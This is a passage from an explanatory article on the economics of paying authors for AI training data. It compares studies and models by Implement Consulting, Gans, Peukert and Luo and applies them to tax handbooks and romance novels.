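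Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026) also argues for the current EU rules. Google and CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, commissioned the study. It puts the gain from AI under those rules at €1.2 trillion a year, the same figure Biga gives for training with no opt-out. Such estimates depend heavily on how fast firms adopt AI, which copyright only partly affects.

GDP is also a poor measure of what readers and authors stand to gain or lose. A free chatbot adds little to GDP, however useful people find it. If a novel goes unwritten, the lost sales reduce GDP, but the value readers would have got from the book beyond its price isn't counted.

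No government has settled this question with its own estimates. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* covers only the four options in its consultation and defers other ideas until there is more evidence.

### Why the answers differ

The models reach different conclusions partly because each compares only some of the possible rules. Gans compares rules for a world without negotiation and does not include a royalty fund. Luo and colleagues compare payment with no payment on a single platform.

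The economists also have different kinds of work in mind, and their models differ less when applied to the same kind. A tax handbook goes out of date within a year, and a chatbot's answer can replace it. Peukert's formula would support a royalty to keep new editions coming, and Gans would let the publisher claim its losses. Romance novels are plentiful, date slowly and can usually replace one another as training material. Peukert's formula therefore gives little reason to pay for new ones, courts would rarely award damages under Gans's rule, and hardly any author would pass the test in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*.

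Yet in romance, AI-written books also compete directly with human ones, and a novelist is likely to lose more from that competition than from leakage or a missing training fee. Only Luo and colleagues model such competition in detail, and they don't ask whether it stops new work from being made. To decide whether a payment would benefit readers of novels, an economist would need to combine their account of lost customers with Peukert's account of new works, and estimate how much readers would have valued the novels that were never written.
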